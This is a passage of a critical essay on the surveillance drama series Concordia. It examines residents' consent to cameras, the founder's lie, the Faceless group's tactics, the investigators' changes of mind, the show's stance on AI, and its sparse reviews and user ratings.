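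Nay would never live in the town, which for him is "an absolute dystopia". He said he could imagine nothing worse than cameras and microphones following him through his private life, and that he runs away when someone gets out a camera at a family party. This is consistent with his view that others might reasonably choose to live there, as long as the choice is really theirs.

### Who has agreed to it?

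Nay described Concordia as a town of immigrants who knowingly accept its conditions. That fits later arrivals such as Oliver's mother, Cathy, but the first residents already lived in Skällrea when Juliane asked them to accept cameras. Anyone who disagreed had to live with the cameras or leave home. The town was also deciding in the aftermath of 22 children's deaths. Although grieving people can make sound decisions, that was a bad time to ask them for a permanent one.

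Nay's examples of acceptable monitoring also differ from the monitoring in the town. He mentioned smartwatches that track a person's health, and algorithms that monitor flight plans and train timetables. But a patient can take off a watch, and the travel algorithms track traffic rather than passengers' private lives. Concordia can't let residents switch off their own cameras, because someone planning an attack would be the first to do it. Each resident is therefore agreeing to the surveillance of the neighbours too, which makes the arrangement more like a law than a purchase. People who disagree with a law can still be bound by it, but they normally get a vote, and there is no sign that Concordia's residents have one.

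In the finale, Thea wants to move her family of four to the town, but she is the only one clearly in favour. Her husband, Alexandre, agrees reluctantly. Her mother, Veronica, has dementia and may not be able to understand the decision, and her son, Talon, will have to go where his parents go.

The recordings of Talon could follow him into adult life. There is nothing sinister about Thea deciding for him, since parents make big decisions for their children all the time, but a child born in Concordia's first year would now be about 20, with an entire childhood on file and no say in whether it was recorded. The town could let residents delete their childhood recordings at 18, but none of the accounts of the series mentions such a rule.

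Juliane might answer that adults consent by staying. The philosopher David Hume attacked a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining on board, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Leaving Concordia is much easier than that. Gothenburg is next door, and Sweden has public healthcare and free schools. Someone who left would lose a home and perhaps a job, but could still see a doctor. So the choice to stay is freer than the town's generous benefits suggest, at least for Swedes. The refugees in the early outline of the series would have had much less choice, because they might have had nowhere safe to go.

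Refusing also becomes harder with time. When Cathy first considered moving, she could turn Juliane down and be no worse off, but once she had a house and friends in the town, refusing meant losing them. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) separates offers from threats by whether refusing leaves people worse off. By this test, Juliane's terms start as an offer and gradually come to resemble a threat, even if she never changes them. She could partly fix this by promising a year's rent and help finding work to anyone who wanted to leave. The number who accepted would also be better evidence of contentment than any interview.

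Visitors have less at stake, but they also have less choice than it seems. Thea could refuse to hand over her devices on arrival, but then she couldn't do her job. Some outsiders get no choice. The town tracked Oliver's heart rate on his trips to meet someone who lived elsewhere, and Noah had the company spy on Thea's family before they had agreed to move.

### A bargain based on a lie

The founding secret creates a different problem, because even a free choice can be misinformed. A lie matters most when the truth could have changed the decision. If Skällrea's parents had known about Blom's mistake, they might have asked for better psychiatric care before asking for cameras. The lie matters less for someone who moved there fifteen years later for a job.

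The deception doesn't necessarily void the whole arrangement. Contract law generally lets people who were deceived into signing choose whether to cancel or carry on once they know the truth. Juliane could give the residents the same choice by telling them everything and asking for their consent again. Many would probably stay, since the healthcare and the schools are real. Noah fears that the truth would ruin the project, but if it would make residents withdraw their consent, that is a reason to tell them.

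The residents in the interviews also made it a condition that they know how the town uses their data. The town had already broken it, because Oliver had been using the system to spy on women and nobody had told them.

### What the Faceless get right

Leon rejects even well-meant surveillance, including, as Nay told ZDF, by an algorithm as benevolent as its programmers can make it, so he doesn't have to show that Juliane is wicked. One reason to agree with him is that people who know an analyst may be watching can never be sure they are alone, however kind the analyst is. Another is that the cameras stay when kind people leave their jobs. The plot strongly supports this second reason, because Oliver and Noah both abuse a system that was supposedly built to help people.

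But Leon's rule is too strict. Veronica might be safer with a sensor that alerted Alexandre when she opened the front door at night. Leon would apparently forbid it even if she had asked for it before she became ill. Nay holds the narrower view that nobody should watch people's private lives against their will, which would allow the sensor but still rule out much of Concordia.

The Faceless also do much to discredit themselves. They publish stolen footage of residents, which violates the privacy they claim to defend. If Leon wanted to prove that the recordings were never secure, he could have privately sent a few residents their own footage. He then orders Hanna Bremer's murder. According to Reel Mockery, when Tessa confronts him, he practically admits it and says desperate times justify it.

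The threat doesn't work. Bremer accepts a smaller launch party and a security detail, then releases a video that condemns violent groups and promises that Kopwitz will go ahead. Because of the threat, she doesn't have to answer Leon's argument. It is also hard for viewers to give the argument much thought while he is hunting for Elodie with a gun, though it is no worse for coming from a would-be murderer.

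Tessa would have been a better advocate. She is angry that Bremer won't back down, but she objects to the killings and gets shot while protecting Elodie. Her story also illustrates what the group fears, since just switching on her phone brings a gunman after her. If the writers had given Leon's argument to Tessa and kept his violence, the debate would have been much more even.

### Isabelle and Thea change places

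The writers also use the two investigators to present both sides of the argument, and TVmaze's summary of episode 5 describes their changes of mind together.

Isabelle is a believer at first and quarrels with Oskar, the Swedish police investigator, but she eventually gives him evidence against her mother-in-law. According to the French summary on TheTVDB, the revelations shake her faith in the idea of an AI-run town and in Noah and Juliane.

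Isabelle's loss of faith in the whole idea is understandable, even though what she discovers is about two people rather than the cameras, and an honest founder might have run the same system well. She was an honest insider with a senior job, and she still lost access to the files as soon as they threatened Juliane, so she has good reason to think that the system can't be corrected from inside. She still ends up relying on Oskar's traffic cameras and phone records, which shows that she objects only to surveillance her own family controls.

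Thea's change has more to do with exhaustion. On her first evening in town, she searches her suite in a panic for her medication, then makes small talk on a video call with her son and her husband, Alexandre, who is at home in London looking after her mother. Alexandre is French, and Doelger told Edwards that the character has been thinking since Brexit that "maybe they don't want us here". In episode 4 the family comes to visit, and Reel Mockery notes that Thea spends only a few minutes settling them into her apartment before going back to work.

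Concordia is supposed to fix all of this at once. Thea tells Alexandre that Talon will have more freedom and that he himself will have time for his own work. She wants help with her family, not a lower murder rate, and getting that help means living with the cameras.

Thea must be one of the best-informed people ever to move to Concordia. She knows that the company spied on her family, and she appears to know about the phone record that implicates Noah. She has enough information to consent, but she is tired, and the town is offering her a job and a house while she holds evidence against the founder's son. The offer works like a bribe even if nobody intended one. Her decision is believable, and it is a better argument against Juliane's bargain than anything Leon says, because it shows that people who badly need care will accept almost any conditions attached to it.

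### Does the series take a position on AI?

"Ultimately the show doesn't take a POV on AI," Doelger told Edwards. He said people often approach the subject with fixed ideas, and asked why AI had to be bad. Nay thought the scripts struck an extremely good balance between dystopia and utopia and left viewers a lot of room to make up their own minds, which supports Doelger's claim. The two investigators also reach opposite conclusions, and neither seems foolish.

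The marketing was much less balanced. ZDF calls the series *Concordia – Tödliche Utopie*, or "deadly utopia", and in its description the town's façade crumbles after the murder. Vogue Scandinavia, introducing an interview with Nanna Blondell, called the setting "a dystopian world", although Doelger had told Edwards that it was "not a dystopian vision". The festival Seriencamp's programme note describes the town both as the nightmares of classic science fiction come true and as a flourishing utopia. Doelger can't be blamed for every headline, but few viewers in Germany would have come to a series called "deadly utopia" with an open mind.

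The plot is fairly neutral on whether AI is good or bad, but it presents people as the source of the danger. That view is reasonable, though not neutral, and Heaven of Horror found it familiar from other science fiction. Many critics of surveillance worry about what the software does when everyone is behaving well, such as repeatedly flagging an anxious person. Doelger's claim would be more convincing if an innocent resident suffered from a false alarm, but none does in the available accounts of the plot.

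The series is also somewhat biased against the town. The writers build Concordia on a lie, which makes it easy to reject without deciding whether surveillance is acceptable. A story with an honest founder, no murder and a resident who still wanted the cameras gone would have made that question harder to avoid, though it would probably have been less suspenseful.

### Reviews and ratings

Professional reviews are scarce. No reviews from the German, French or Japanese press have turned up, nor have audience figures from ZDF. The *Concordia tv series* page on FilmAffinity, a Spanish film database, listed no critics' reviews in June 2026. Scandinavian newspapers may have covered the series because it is set in the region. The two reviews below come from small genre and recap sites and are far too little to establish a critical consensus.

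Karina Adelgaard of Heaven of Horror reviewed only the first two episodes. She found the theme interesting and was curious about the answers, but thought the series had too many characters, too many small stories, too much "fluff" and too little tension to make her wait for new episodes each week. She was very pleased that the Swedish characters speak Swedish when they are alone together, and the Germans German, because she strongly dislikes characters speaking English when it would be unnatural.

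Reel Mockery's reviewer disagreed about the tension, calling the first episode "incredibly suspenseful". The reviewer found the idea intriguing and was reminded of *Twin Peaks* and *Wayward Pines*, two American series about towns with secrets, but thought some of the acting was "horrendous". The first episode and the finale each got 5 out of 10. The reviewer enjoyed the series as a whole but found the finale unimpressive and some parts confusing and poorly edited. The review also called the school-shooting theme a bit trite, though it said the writers had given it an intriguing twist. The site doesn't appear to have rated the series overall.

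User ratings are low, but very few people have voted. On 13 May 2026, TVmaze showed 5.3 out of 10 from nine votes. On 19 June 2026, the streaming comparison site unSUB listed a rating of 4.7 out of 10 from six votes on the film database TMDB. With six votes, one person switching from 1 to 10 would raise the average by 1.5 points, so the gap between TVmaze and TMDB is not meaningful. unSUB also listed the series as free to watch on Tubi, an American streaming service, so lack of access may not explain the small number of votes.
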